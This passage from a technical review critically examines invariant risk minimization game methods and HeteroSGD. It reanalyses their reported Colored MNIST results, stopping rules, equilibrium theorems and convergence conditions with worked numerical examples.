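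V-IRM on Colored Fashion MNIST comes closest to that, at 68.7% and 70.4%. On Colored MNIST, though, V-IRM still relies on colour and is 20 points less accurate when the colour is misleading. F-IRM has nearly lost its dependence on colour on Colored MNIST, but on Colored Fashion MNIST it is more accurate when the colour is misleading. There it partly predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests, which helps at test only because the test set reverses the colours.

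V-IRM more obviously uses the spurious feature backwards on Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, where the position of a small patch replaces colour. Its accuracy was 47.7% in training, slightly worse than guessing, and 61.5% at test. By the same arithmetic, it was right on about 45% of images when the patch indicated the correct label and 63% when it didn't.

### Why training accuracy is near 63%

On Colored MNIST, F-IRM has lost most of its reliance on colour, but it has also failed to learn shape well. Its training accuracy is 63%, while shape alone allows 75%. A small network can learn the digit task, since ERM reached 71.8% in training and 71.4% at test with the colour removed.

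The stopping rule may be partly responsible. It ends a run when training accuracy dips below a threshold, so the reported accuracy must also be below it. The rule applies whether the dip comes only from less reliance on colour or also from damage to the use of shape. A threshold just above 75% would suit a shape-based model better, but setting it there requires knowing that shape is right 75% of the time, and in a real task that number is usually unknown.

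Short training could also contribute. A run can end soon after its first pass through the data, when each classifier in F-IRM has had only half of the updates. The networks also used a dropout setting of 0.75, which usually means switching off a random three quarters of the units at each step. Ahuja and colleagues don't report runs that separate these causes.

### Does the game really have lower variance?

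Ahuja and colleagues present low variance as one of the game's main advantages over IRMv1. On Colored MNIST, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.7 points for F-IRM and 9.6 for IRMv1. There are two reasons to discount this comparison.

One is the stopping rule. If every run ends just after training accuracy falls below the same threshold, the final training accuracies will be close together whatever the method. The IRMv1 runs instead stopped after 500 steps. In an extreme case, Gupta and colleagues reran V-IRM on Colored MNIST five times, and the standard deviation of training accuracy was 0.03 percentage points, or about 18 images out of 60,000. Separate runs of a game that swings between features are unlikely to agree that closely by chance. A shared threshold would explain the agreement, unless the figure is a misprint.

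The effect on test accuracy is less certain, because models with the same training accuracy can perform very differently at test. A training accuracy of 75% could come from $a = b = 75\%$, which gives 75% at test, or from $a = 85\%$ and $b = 18\%$, which gives 25%. IRMv1's accuracy on Colored Fashion MNIST, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.3 points in training and 12.4 at test. So the threshold probably doesn't account for all of the game's consistency. Running the game for a fixed number of steps, or applying the threshold to IRMv1, would show how much the threshold contributes, but Ahuja and colleagues did neither.

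The other reason is the IRMv1 baseline. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a different invariance method, lists the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues selected for IRMv1 by a random search over 50 trials. They include a penalty weight of about 91,257, a delay of 190 steps before the penalty applies, and a batch size of 25,000. Ahuja and colleagues kept the penalty weight and the delay but cut the batch size to 256. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the penalty's gradient, and the huge weight multiplies the noise. They also trained for 500 steps, which is only a few passes through the data with batches of that size. (They did try IRMv1 with and without a rescaling of the loss, and reported whichever was more accurate.)

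Arjovsky and colleagues had reported a test accuracy of 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. F-IRM's 59.9% is seven points lower and no more consistent. However, IRMv1 can be erratic even without this change. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the original experiment, reached over 60% test accuracy after much tuning, but found that training could be quite unstable depending on the random seed.

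Low variance is not always a good sign. The game's smallest standard deviation at test was 0.15 points, for V-IRM on Colored Desprites, where its mean accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing. ERM without colour reached 67.0%.

### Replications

Gupta and colleagues came closest to replicating the original game when they reran it as a baseline for their own version, which uses past models to smooth the swings. Their reruns aren't independent, because Ahuja co-wrote both papers.

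| Dataset and method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, F-IRM | 55.8 ± 2.0 | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Colored MNIST, V-IRM | 56.4 ± 0.03 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 54.9 | 64.8 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, F-IRM | 75.1 ± 1.4 | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, V-IRM | 69.9 ± 4.6 | 69.9 ± 1.3 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

The reruns reproduce the high test accuracies on Colored Fashion MNIST. V-IRM's average there shows no dependence on colour, although a mean over five runs could hide dependence in opposite directions. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy is about 7 points higher than in the original for F-IRM and 15 points higher for V-IRM, while training accuracy is nearly 8 points lower for both, as expected if the new runs stopped at a lower point in the swing. Gupta and colleagues infer from the high test accuracy that none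 of their variants relies on spurious correlations. The same inference would fail for these reruns, because on Colored MNIST both methods do better when the colour is wrong than when it is right, by about 14 points for F-IRM and just under 10 for V-IRM.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* found a similar trade-off among several approximations to IRM on Colored MNIST, with test accuracy rising as training accuracy fell. It treats this as evidence that the methods had not learned invariant features. The trade-off can also make the threshold rule look successful when it stops at too low a training accuracy. On this benchmark, a model that moves from ignoring colour to reversing the link between colour and label seen in training loses training accuracy and gains test accuracy.

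*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* translated the game's code from TensorFlow to PyTorch and trained every method for 500 passes through the data with large batches, or 200 with small ones. Fixing the length of training removes the stopping threshold, but if the game is still swinging, the result depends on where in the cycle training ends.

The same paper warns that a poor evaluation metric can give a false sense of invariance, and proposes testing in several environments with different distributions. In the F-IRM rerun on Colored MNIST, the accuracies of 53.6% and 68.0% imply an overall accuracy of about 55% where colour is wrong 10% of the time and 67% where it is wrong 90% of the time. Testing only on a set with reversed colours would miss the lower figure.

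## Does the game have an equilibrium, and what makes training settle?

With no limit on the weights, the ensemble game has an equilibrium only if the same classifier is already best in every environment. A hard limit on each weight guarantees an equilibrium, and under strong assumptions, best response dynamics then reach it. But the model that training settles on may still use the spurious feature. The proofs come from *Linear Regression Games*, in which Ahuja and colleagues replace the original game's neural networks with linear regression models, which are simple enough to solve exactly.

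As in F-IRM, the players predict from the raw input. Player $e$ chooses a weight vector $w_e$, and both players predict with the sum $w_1 + w_2$. The earlier game used the average instead, which only rescales the weights. The risk is the mean squared error. The least-squares solution $w_e^*$ is the weight vector with the lowest error on environment $e$'s data alone.

Proposition 1 covers two environments. If $w_1^* = w_2^*$, any two weight vectors that add up to this common solution form an equilibrium. If $w_1^* \neq w_2^*$, the game has no pure equilibrium, "pure" meaning that each player picks one weight vector instead of choosing at random among several. The proof takes the gradient of each player's risk with respect to its own weights,

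$$\nabla_{w_e} R_e = 2\Sigma_e (w_1 + w_2) - 2\rho_e,$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the features in environment $e$ (they have mean zero) and $\rho_e$ is their covariance with the label. The gradient is zero only if $w_1 + w_2 = \Sigma_e^{-1}\rho_e = w_e^*$. At an equilibrium both gradients must be zero, so the same sum would have to equal both $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. With more than two environments, one disagreement is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

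### One feature, two environments

Suppose a single feature has a best weight of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Both players' weights start at zero, and the players take turns making exact best responses.

| Round | $w_1$ | Sum after player 1 moves | $w_2$ | Sum after player 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
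| 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The sum alternates between 0.8 and 0.6 forever. One weight rises by 0.2 each round and the other falls by 0.2, so the gap between them grows by 0.4 a round without limit.

If both weights must stay between −2 and 2, player 1 reaches 2.0 in round 7, and player 2 responds with −1.4. In round 8 player 1's best weight would be 2.2, but the limit keeps it at 2.0, so player 2's best weight is still −1.4. Training has settled, and the combined model's weight on the feature is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6.

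With best weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the same limit gives a different result. Player 1 moves to 0.8 and player 2 to −1.4. Player 1 would then choose 2.2 but is capped at 2.0, and player 2 would then choose −2.6 but is capped at −2.0. The weights now sum to zero. Player 1 would still do better with a higher sum and player 2 with a lower one, but both are at their limits.

The settled weight is always the median of zero and the two environments' best weights. Limiting the weights therefore removes a spurious feature if its best weight is positive in one environment and negative in the other. If both best weights have the same sign, the game settles on the one closer to zero. This happened in the colour-only example with weights limited to ±5, where the best colour weight is positive in both environments of Colored MNIST and the game settled on the lower one.

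If the two environments have equal amounts of data and the feature varies equally in both, ERM's weight is the average, which is 0.7 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. The game improves on ERM by 0.1 in both examples. Unbalanced data can make this advantage larger or smaller. With 90% of the data from the first environment, ERM's weight in the second example rises to 0.66, while the game's is still zero. With 90% from the second environment, ERM's weight in the first example falls to 0.62, almost the same as the game's 0.6.

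### Why the limit matters, and why training can look finished too early

In the first example, both players are in effect lowering the same function. If the feature has variance 1, write $s = w_1 + w_2$ for the sum and $d = w_1 - w_2$ for the gap. Then each player's gradient is the gradient, with respect to its own weight, of

$$P = s^2 - 1.4\,s - 0.2\,d.$$

This function has its minimum over $s$ at 0.7, which is ERM's answer. It has no minimum over $d$, because a larger gap always lowers it, so there is no equilibrium without a limit. Once $w_1$ reaches its limit of 2, the gap can grow only if $w_2$ falls, which also lowers the sum, and the best compromise is $s = 0.6$.

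So the useful part of the solution comes entirely from hitting the limit. Before that, a game played with small gradient steps behaves like ERM. With the step size of 0.005 that Ahuja and colleagues use in their experiments, and ignoring sampling noise, the sum comes within 0.005 of 0.7 after about 250 rounds and stays there while the gap slowly grows. $w_1$ reaches its limit only after about 1,650 rounds, and the sum then moves from 0.7 to 0.6 over the next 300 or so.

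Stopping when the combined model's loss flattens, after 250 rounds, would give an ERM solution. The individual weights are still moving at that point, so they are a better signal of when to stop.

A soft penalty on large weights doesn't have the same effect as a hard limit. Suppose each player adds $\lambda \|w_e\|^2$ to its risk. The equilibrium conditions are then $\Sigma_e(w_1 + w_2) - \rho_e + \lambda w_e = 0$ for both players, and adding them gives

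$$(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 + \lambda I)(w_1 + w_2) = \rho_1 + \rho_2.$$

The penalised game has an equilibrium, but the combined model there is the ridge regression solution (least squares with a penalty on large weights) for the two environments weighted equally, which is a slightly shrunken version of ERM. The original image experiments also used a soft penalty on large weights, so we can't assume it had the same effect as a hard limit on the weights.

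### The general theorems

Ahuja and colleagues extend the one-feature result to many features under three assumptions:

1. In each environment the features have mean zero, and none of them is an exact linear combination of the others.
2. Every weight in both least-squares solutions lies within the limits.
3. Any feature whose best weight differs between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature.

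Theorem 2 then describes the combined weights at any equilibrium of the bounded game. In their notation it is a product of indicator functions, but for each feature $i$ it amounts to the rule above:

$$\bar{w}_i = \mathrm{median}\left(0,\; w_{1i}^*,\; w_{2i}^*\right).$$

A feature with the same best weight in both environments keeps that weight. The size of the limit doesn't appear in the formula, so training with a larger limit reaches the same answer but takes longer.

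Theorem 3 guarantees that, under the same assumptions, best response dynamics with exact responses reach this solution. The algorithm stops when neither player has changed its weights in a full round, which with exact responses means that the players are at an equilibrium. The paper bounds the number of turns by $2w^{\sup}/\Delta_{\min}$, where $w^{\sup}$ is the limit and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero difference between the environments' best weights for any feature. In the first example the bound is 4/0.2 = 20, and the game needs 14 turns. In the second it is about 2.9, but the game takes four turns, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does show that training is slowest when the environments disagree only slightly.

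The proof depends on the third assumption, which lets the problem split into a separate small game for each disputed feature. This assumption also excludes the cases that people care about most. In Colored MNIST, the colour is an effect of the label and the shape is correlated with the label, so shape and colour are correlated with each other. The convergence theorem therefore wouldn't apply even if the classifier were linear and the loss were squared error.

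The theorem does cover a model with hidden common causes. Some features cause the label, with weights $\gamma$ that are the same in every environment. Other, spurious features have no effect on the label, but a hidden variable influences both them and the label, with strengths that vary by environment. The ideal predictor uses $\gamma$ for the causes and zero for everything else. Proposition 4 also requires the matrix that links the hidden variables to the spurious features to be orthogonal, which makes the spurious features uncorrelated. The equilibrium of the bounded game is then closer to the ideal predictor than ERM is, whatever the proportions of data from the two environments, apart from a few exact ties. If every spurious weight changes sign between the environments, the game recovers the ideal predictor exactly. Best response dynamics reach this equilibrium (Proposition 5).

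Two environments are enough for the bounded game, which requires solving only a sequence of ordinary least-squares problems. The IRM guarantee for linear models needs a number of environments that grows with the number of features, and it applies to a non-convex problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably.

### More environments, and correlated features

One might expect a third environment to help. It can do the opposite. With an odd number of environments, the players above and below the median cancel each other out at their limits, and the combined weight is the median of the best weights. (With an even number, it is the middle one of zero and the two central weights.)

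If two environments have best weights of −0.6 and 0.8 for the feature, the two-player game removes it. If a third environment with a best weight of 0.7 is added, the game settles on 0.7, while ERM's weight would be 0.3, again with equal amounts of data and equal variance. ERM is therefore closer to the ideal weight of zero. Ahuja and colleagues say that their comparison with ERM extends to more than two environments, but this example satisfies their conditions and contradicts that claim, so the guarantee holds only for two environments.

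If the disputed features are correlated but the covariance matrix of the features is the same in both environments, the equilibria have a property called variational stability. An existing theorem on learning in games then guarantees that a method related to gradient descent will converge. The covariance matrix is the same, for example, if the environments differ only in the label noise and in how strongly the hidden variables affect the label.

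The paper claims the same when one covariance matrix is at least as large as the other in every direction and equal to it in some. Its proof uses the inequality $a^\top \Lambda b \ge \lambda_{\min}\, a^\top b$ for a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with smallest entry $\lambda_{\min}$. This inequality is false in general. For example, with $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, $a = (0, -2)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the left side is −2 and the right side is 0. The claim might still be true, but it needs another proof.

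### What the linear experiments found

The experiments go beyond the cases the theory covers, because their spurious features are effects of the label. The smallest experiment has one cause and one effect of the label, so the ideal weights are (1, 0). The error below is the squared distance from these weights.

| Method | Weights on cause and effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, limit 2 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.005 |
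| Bounded game, limit 5 | (0.95, 0.04) | 0.005 |
| Unbounded game | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| Game with a soft penalty ($\ell_2$) | (0.33, 0.63) | 0.83 |
| ERM | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| IRMv1 | (0.63, 0.44) | 0.33 |

The unbounded game and ERM have the same weights to two decimal places, and the soft penalty shrinks them slightly, as the calculations above predict. Both limits give the same answer, although training took more steps with the larger one.

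The bounded game looks excellent here, but the setting favours it. The label noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2.0 in the other. Suppose the label affects the spurious feature with strength 1 in both, which reproduces the ERM row almost exactly. Least squares on the quieter environment alone would then give (0.96, 0.04). That is also an equilibrium of the bounded game, and it is practically the solution that the game found. So the game may have done little more than pick out the environment with less noise. (This is useful if nobody knows which environment that is, of course.)

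A larger experiment has five causes and five spurious features. The comparison includes invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method that uses statistical tests to decide which features are causes. The table gives errors for 100 and 1,000 samples. A model with all weights at zero would have an error of 5.

| What differs between the environments | Samples | Bounded game | ERM | IRMv1 | ICP |
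|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 100 | 4.22 | 4.35 | 3.06 | 7.91 |
| Label noise | 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 |
| Label noise, with hidden causes | 100 | 6.24 | 4.25 | 3.39 | 6.55 |
| Label noise, with hidden causes | 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Feature noise | 100 | 7.98 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 3.46 |
| Feature noise | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| Feature noise, with hidden causes | 100 | 9.86 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 3.49 |
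| Feature noise, with hidden causes | 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 |

With 1,000 samples, the bounded game beats ERM in all four settings. It does best where one environment has little label noise, as in the small example. The paper doesn't compare the game with least squares on each environment separately, which would show how much the game adds. ICP is far more accurate than the game where only the feature noise differs and there are no hidden causes.

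In three of the four settings, the game trained on 100 samples does worse than a model that always predicts zero. Lack of data may not be the only reason. Ahuja and colleagues trained with gradient steps for 200 passes through the data, in batches of 128, rather than until the weights stopped changing. Small datasets therefore got far fewer updates, and the players may not have reached their limits. The results can't separate the effect of having less data from the effect of stopping too soon.

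IRMv1 may also have been at a disadvantage. With only two environments available, the experimenters chose its settings using held-out data from those environments, which tends to favour models that use the spurious feature.

### Smoothing the swings

None of this applies directly to neural networks, which lack a theorem like the ones above. In *FL Games*, Gupta and colleagues try to reduce the swings in practice. They work in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each device acts as an environment and controls one classifier. Communication is slow and resource-intensive, so training should take as few rounds as possible.

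Their main change is a memory. Each player responds to the average of its opponents' last five models, where the original game used only the latest one. Gupta and colleagues compare this to a smoothing filter. (The printed formula also adds the opponents' current models, which would count every opponent twice. The description in words has no such term.)

In the one-feature example, averaging over five models makes the swings five times smaller. With exact responses and no limit, once the buffers are full, the sum alternates between 0.72 and 0.68 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, and each weight drifts by 0.04 a round instead of 0.2. The smaller swings are centred on ERM's solution, however. With a limit, the players would still reach the same equilibrium, but about five times more slowly, because the drift takes them there. In this example, smoothing makes the curve steadier without making the model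 any more invariant.

On images, the memory made accuracy swing less often. With a fixed representation, accuracy had swung at every round. With a buffer of five models, Gupta and colleagues saw swings about every 50 rounds on Colored MNIST and about every 40 on their other three datasets. That leaves more time to choose a stopping point, but someone still has to decide at which part of the cycle to stop.

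### Moving at the same time

The other change is to let all players move at once. In the original game they take turns, so a full cycle with ten devices takes ten rounds. In the experiments, going from 2 to 10 devices sharply increased the number of rounds the sequential game needed, but not the number the parallel game needed.

Having the players move at the same time can make the swings worse, though. In the example with best weights of 0.8 and 0.6, both players start at zero and jump to those weights. The sum is 1.4, which is too high for both, so they both correct and it drops to 0. It then alternates between 1.4 and 0. This happens even with a perfectly invariant feature. If its best weight is 1 in both environments, simultaneous exact responses give sums of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, although the game has an equilibrium. Taking turns would settle it in one move. A buffer of five models also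 stops the swings, which is a good reason to combine the two changes. Small gradient steps are a milder remedy.

The table gives the results on Colored Fashion MNIST. The last two columns show accuracy separately for images whose colour indicates the correct label and images whose colour is misleading, calculated as before. "Fast" means that each update of the representation uses all the data instead of one batch.

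| Version of the game | Rounds to "equilibrium" | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed representation, sequential | 158.0 | 75.1 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Fixed, sequential, smoothed | 113.2 | 75.2 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, parallel | 134.2 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| Fixed, parallel, smoothed | 58.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
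| Learned representation, sequential | 454.8 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Learned, sequential, smoothed, fast | 189.0 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 76.2 | 69.2 |
| Learned, parallel | 367.3 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 65.6 | 70.3 |
| Learned, parallel, smoothed, fast | 127.8 | 71.9 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 69.1 |

On this dataset, the smoothed parallel game with a fixed representation came close to the ideal accuracy of 75%, and its accuracy differed by only about two points between helpful and misleading colours.

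The drop from 158.0 rounds to 58.4 is harder to interpret, because these figures may only count the rounds until the accuracy threshold ended a run. With swings about every 40 rounds, 58.4 rounds would span one or two swings.

A round also means different things in different rows. In the sequential game with a fixed representation, one player moves per round, judging by how Gupta and colleagues describe the warm-up. In the parallel game, both move. The smoothed parallel game therefore took about 117 classifier updates, compared with about 113 for the smoothed sequential game. The parallel version reduced communication, as intended, but not computation. Each round of the fast versions involves even more work, because a full pass over 60,000 images takes about 234 batches of 256.

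On Spurious CIFAR10, a set of photographs in which the position of a black patch is the spurious feature, the smoothed parallel game with a fixed representation needed 217.6 rounds, compared with 339.5 for the basic game. But its accuracy was 57.0% in training and 54.7% at test, hardly better than guessing on a task with two classes.

The problem is different on Colored MNIST, where the parallel game with a learned representation had the highest test accuracy, 68.3%, but a training accuracy of only 52.9%. Gupta and colleagues credit this model with learning truly causal features. However, the two figures imply that it was about 50% accurate when the colour suggested the right label and 70% accurate when it suggested the wrong one. The model therefore tended to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, and did so more than any other version of the game in their comparison.

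*Invariant Language Modeling* by Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) applies V-IRM, the version of the game with a learned representation, to language models. Gupta and colleagues count this as a success for V-IRM at a larger scale, but they also say that V-IRM converges slowly because it uses an extra round for the representation. Good results on language tasks are a reason to use the method, but they don't show that the players reached an equilibrium.

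### Settling on a less invariant model

In the experiment described earlier, Gupta and colleagues let each player train for longer before the next one moved because extra computation on a device uses fewer resources than another exchange of messages.

On Colored MNIST, this stopped the swings in training accuracy but lowered test accuracy. On the other three datasets, the longest turns (one pass through all of a player's data) led to faster convergence and higher training accuracy. Test accuracy was fairly high, though lower than with the usual short turns.

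Gupta and colleagues describe the longest turns, which are one pass through the data, as exact best responses. One pass comes closer to an exact best response than a single step does, but it doesn't minimise a neural network's risk.

Better optimisation can lead to a worse model because the game can settle at a non-zero weight. In the one-feature game, the equilibrium weight is 0.6 when the feature is useful in both environments. Colored MNIST is similar, because colour helps in both training environments. The low-colour states that gave the game its good test accuracy come from steps that overshoot, as explained earlier, and longer turns make overshooting less likely.

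The flat training curve may not indicate convergence. With exact responses, only the model's confidence would swing, so accuracy would stay constant even while the two classifiers kept moving apart. The curve could also be flat because the network has memorised its training images. Once it fits nearly all of them, almost no error remains for either player to correct, so both stop moving, regardless of which features they rely on. Plots of the individual classifiers' weights, or of the loss, would help distinguish these cases.

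Gupta and colleagues cite *Linear Regression Games* as a guarantee that the game converges and generalises well even with more local computation. That guarantee requires linear models, squared error, hard limits on the weights and uncorrelated spurious features. They use nonlinear networks and the log loss, and the spurious feature in each of their datasets is an effect of the label. They also report no hard limit on the weights, and the linear game has no equilibrium without one.

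## Can alternating between environments remove spurious features by itself?

Alternating between environments can remove spurious features by itself in at least one kind of model, if the spurious signal changes a lot between environments and the gradient steps are large. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove this for plain gradient descent, with no players, no invariance penalty and no limit on the weights. The training is unusual only in that each batch comes from a single environment.

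Their problem is matrix sensing, which means recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements. Each measurement uses a known $d \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{X}$, and in environment $e$ the response is

$$y = \langle \mathbf{X}, \mathbf{A}^\star \rangle + \langle \mathbf{X}, \mathbf{A}^{(e)} \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. $\mathbf{A}^\star$ is the invariant signal and $\mathbf{A}^{(e)}$ is the spurious one. Both have low rank, so they act in only a few of the $d$ possible directions. The model predicts $\langle \mathbf{X}, \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^\top \rangle$, and training adjusts the $d \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{U}$, starting from a tiny multiple $\alpha$ of the identity.

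Xu and colleagues' HeteroSGD picks one environment at random at each training step and draws the whole batch from it. In PooledSGD, each batch mixes data from all the environments.

### The mechanism in one dimension

If the measurements are exact and the signals' directions are perpendicular, each direction evolves separately. Let $u$ be the model's size in one direction, so that it contributes $u^2$ to the estimate, and let $s$ be the signal there in the current environment. A gradient step of size $\eta$ is then

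$$u \leftarrow u\,\big(1 + \eta\,(s - u^2)\big).$$

While $u$ is small, each step multiplies it by $1 + \eta s$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.5$ and a spurious signal $s$ that alternates between +3 and −1.8, the multipliers are 2.5 and 0.1. Two steps therefore multiply $u$ by 0.25, so $u$ halves per step on average. Pooled training uses the mean signal, +0.6, and multiplies $u$ by 1.3 at every step. An invariant signal of 1 gives a multiplier of 1.5 whether training alternates or pools the environments.

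| Step | Invariant part | Spurious part, pooled | Spurious part, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.081 | 0.00004 |
| 12 | 0.893 | 0.226 | 0.000002 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.537 | under 0.000001 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.755 | under 0.000001 |

Pooled training ends with $u^2 = 0.6$, the average spurious signal, and alternating training ends with almost none of it. (Stopping early would help pooled training too in this example. At step 12 it has learned 80% of the invariant signal but only about 9% of the average spurious one, because the invariant signal is stronger.)

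Alternation works here because successive steps multiply. A gain of 150% followed by a loss of 90% leaves only 25% of the starting value, even though the two multipliers average 1.3.

If the environments come in random order, as in HeteroSGD, the average size of $u$ over all possible sequences still grows by a factor of 1.3 per step. After ten steps the average has grown almost 14-fold, even though a sequence that draws each environment five times shrinks $u$ to about a thousandth of its starting size. The average grows because a few sequences make $u$ very large. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by tracking a fractional power of the size, which gives rare large values less weight. In the example, the average of $\sqrt{u}$ falls by about 5% per step.

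### Small steps and similar environments

With a general step size, two alternating steps multiply a small spurious part by

$$(1 + 3\eta)(1 - 1.8\eta) = 1 + 1.2\eta - 5.4\eta^2.$$

The term in $\eta$ makes the spurious part grow and the term in $\eta^2$ makes it shrink, so it grows overall when the step size is below about 0.22. At a step size of 0.1, it grows by about 3% a step, and alternation only slows this growth.

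For spurious signals $\mu + M$ and $\mu - M$ with a positive mean $\mu$, the same calculation gives the condition

$$\eta > \frac{2\mu}{M^2 - \mu^2}, \qquad M > \mu.$$

The step must also be small enough to keep the lower multiplier positive, or at least small in magnitude. The requirement $M > \mu$ means the spurious signal has to change sign between environments. If the signal is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, both multipliers are above 1 for any step size, and the model learns it.

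This restriction is serious, as Colored MNIST shows. Colour predicts the right label more often than not in both training environments, so its signal has the same sign in both. The loss and model are different in that setting, but nothing in this mechanism would push the model's use of colour towards zero. The bounded linear game has the same weakness.

### What the theorem requires

The main theorem covers many directions and imperfect measurements. The invariant signal has strength 1 in each of its $r_1$ directions. The spurious signal lies in $r_2$ fixed directions, and $\Sigma_{ii}^{(e)}$ is its strength along direction $i$ in environment $e$. The conditions are, slightly simplified:

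1. **Heterogeneity.** Every spurious strength is below $M_1$ in absolute value, and in every spurious direction
$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e\big[\Sigma_{ii}^{(e)}\big]}{1 + \big|\mathbb{E}_e\big[\Sigma_{ii}^{(e)}\big]\big|} > M_2.$$
The spurious directions must also barely interact with one another.
2. **Separation.** The invariant and spurious directions are nearly perpendicular, which is typical of random directions when $d$ is large.
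3. **Measurements.** Each batch approximately preserves the size of low-rank matrices, with a small relative error $\delta$. For fixed ranks, a batch of Gaussian measurements can achieve this with far fewer than $d^2$ samples.
4. **Step size.** $\eta$ lies between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$.
5. **Initial scale.** $\alpha$ lies between $1/d^4$ and $1/d^2$.
6. **Number of steps.** $T$ is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$.

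HeteroSGD then ends close to $\mathbf{A}^\star$ with probability above 0.99. If the ranks and $M_1$ stay fixed, the error is at most a constant times $\log(d)\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the batch size.

A companion theorem shows that PooledSGD fails when the average spurious signal has strength 1 in each of its directions and the batches are large. It converges to the invariant signal plus the average spurious signal. The two signals are equally strong on average and grow at the same rate, so PooledSGD is far from $\mathbf{A}^\star$ at every step and no stopping time works.

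### Why stop at log(1/α)/η?

The invariant part grows by a factor of about $1 + \eta$ per step, so it takes roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/\eta$ steps to grow from $\alpha$ to near 1. Xu and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the invariant part grows to a constant size while the spurious part fluctuates at a low level. In the second, the invariant part approaches 1. Stopping during the first phase would give a model that has learned very little.

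The theorem's guarantee also stops applying if training runs too long, although the theorem doesn't show that longer training would fail. In the table above, the spurious part keeps shrinking because the measurements are perfect. With imperfect measurements, errors keep leaking a little of the other signals into the spurious directions, which prevents the spurious part from shrinking to zero. An unlucky run of environments can then make it grow again. In the one-dimensional example, six draws of +3 in a row multiply it by 244, and any given six draws have a 1 in 64 chance of all being +3. The proof bounds the probability of a large excursion over the whole run, and that bound gets weaker with every extra step. Errors in the remaining directions can also build up over time.

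As a stopping rule, this has the attraction of needing neither test data nor an accuracy threshold. But the time depends on the strength of the invariant signal, which the theorem fixes at 1. At strength 0.1, growth would take about ten times as long, and nobody knows that strength in advance in a real problem. (An extension in the appendix allows invariant signals of different strengths, but it asks for more heterogeneity.)

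### The constants

The step-size interval is very restrictive. It is nonempty only if $24/M_2 < 1/(64M_1)$, which means $M_2 > 1536\,M_1$. A quantity that stays below $M_1$ in size has variance at most $M_1^2$, so $M_2$ has to be below $M_1^2$. Both conditions can hold only if $M_1 > 1536$.

The theorem as stated applies only if the spurious signal is, in some environment, more than about 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one. The step size must then be below about 0.00001, which is "large" only relative to the spurious signal. With $d = 100$ and the largest permitted $\alpha$, the invariant part alone would need over 900,000 steps to grow.

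These numbers reflect the method of proof more than the phenomenon. The upper limit on the step keeps every multiplier close to 1, so that a Taylor approximation is valid. The one-dimensional example works with multipliers of 2.5 and 0.1, which are too far from 1 for that approximation. Even so, we can't use the theorem to predict what happens at ordinary signal strengths, and have only the simulations to go on.

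### The simulations

Xu and colleagues first use one invariant and one spurious direction, with $d = 100$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and batches of 8,000 measurements. The invariant signal is 1, and the spurious signal is $1 + M$ or $1 - M$ with equal probability. At a step size of 0.05, the model learns both signals when $M$ is below about 5 and only the invariant one when $M$ is larger. When they vary the step size instead, the spurious signal disappears at 0.05 and above.

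These settings are far outside the theorem's assumptions. At $M = 5$ the largest spurious signal is 6 and the heterogeneity ratio is 25/2 = 12.5, so the step size would have to be both above 1.92 and below 0.0026, which is impossible. The initial scale is also ten times the permitted maximum. The theorem also requires both ranks to be at least a constant times $(\log d)^4$. For $d = 100$, $(\log d)^4$ is about 450, but both ranks here are 1. The effect seems to hold well beyond the conditions that the proof covers.

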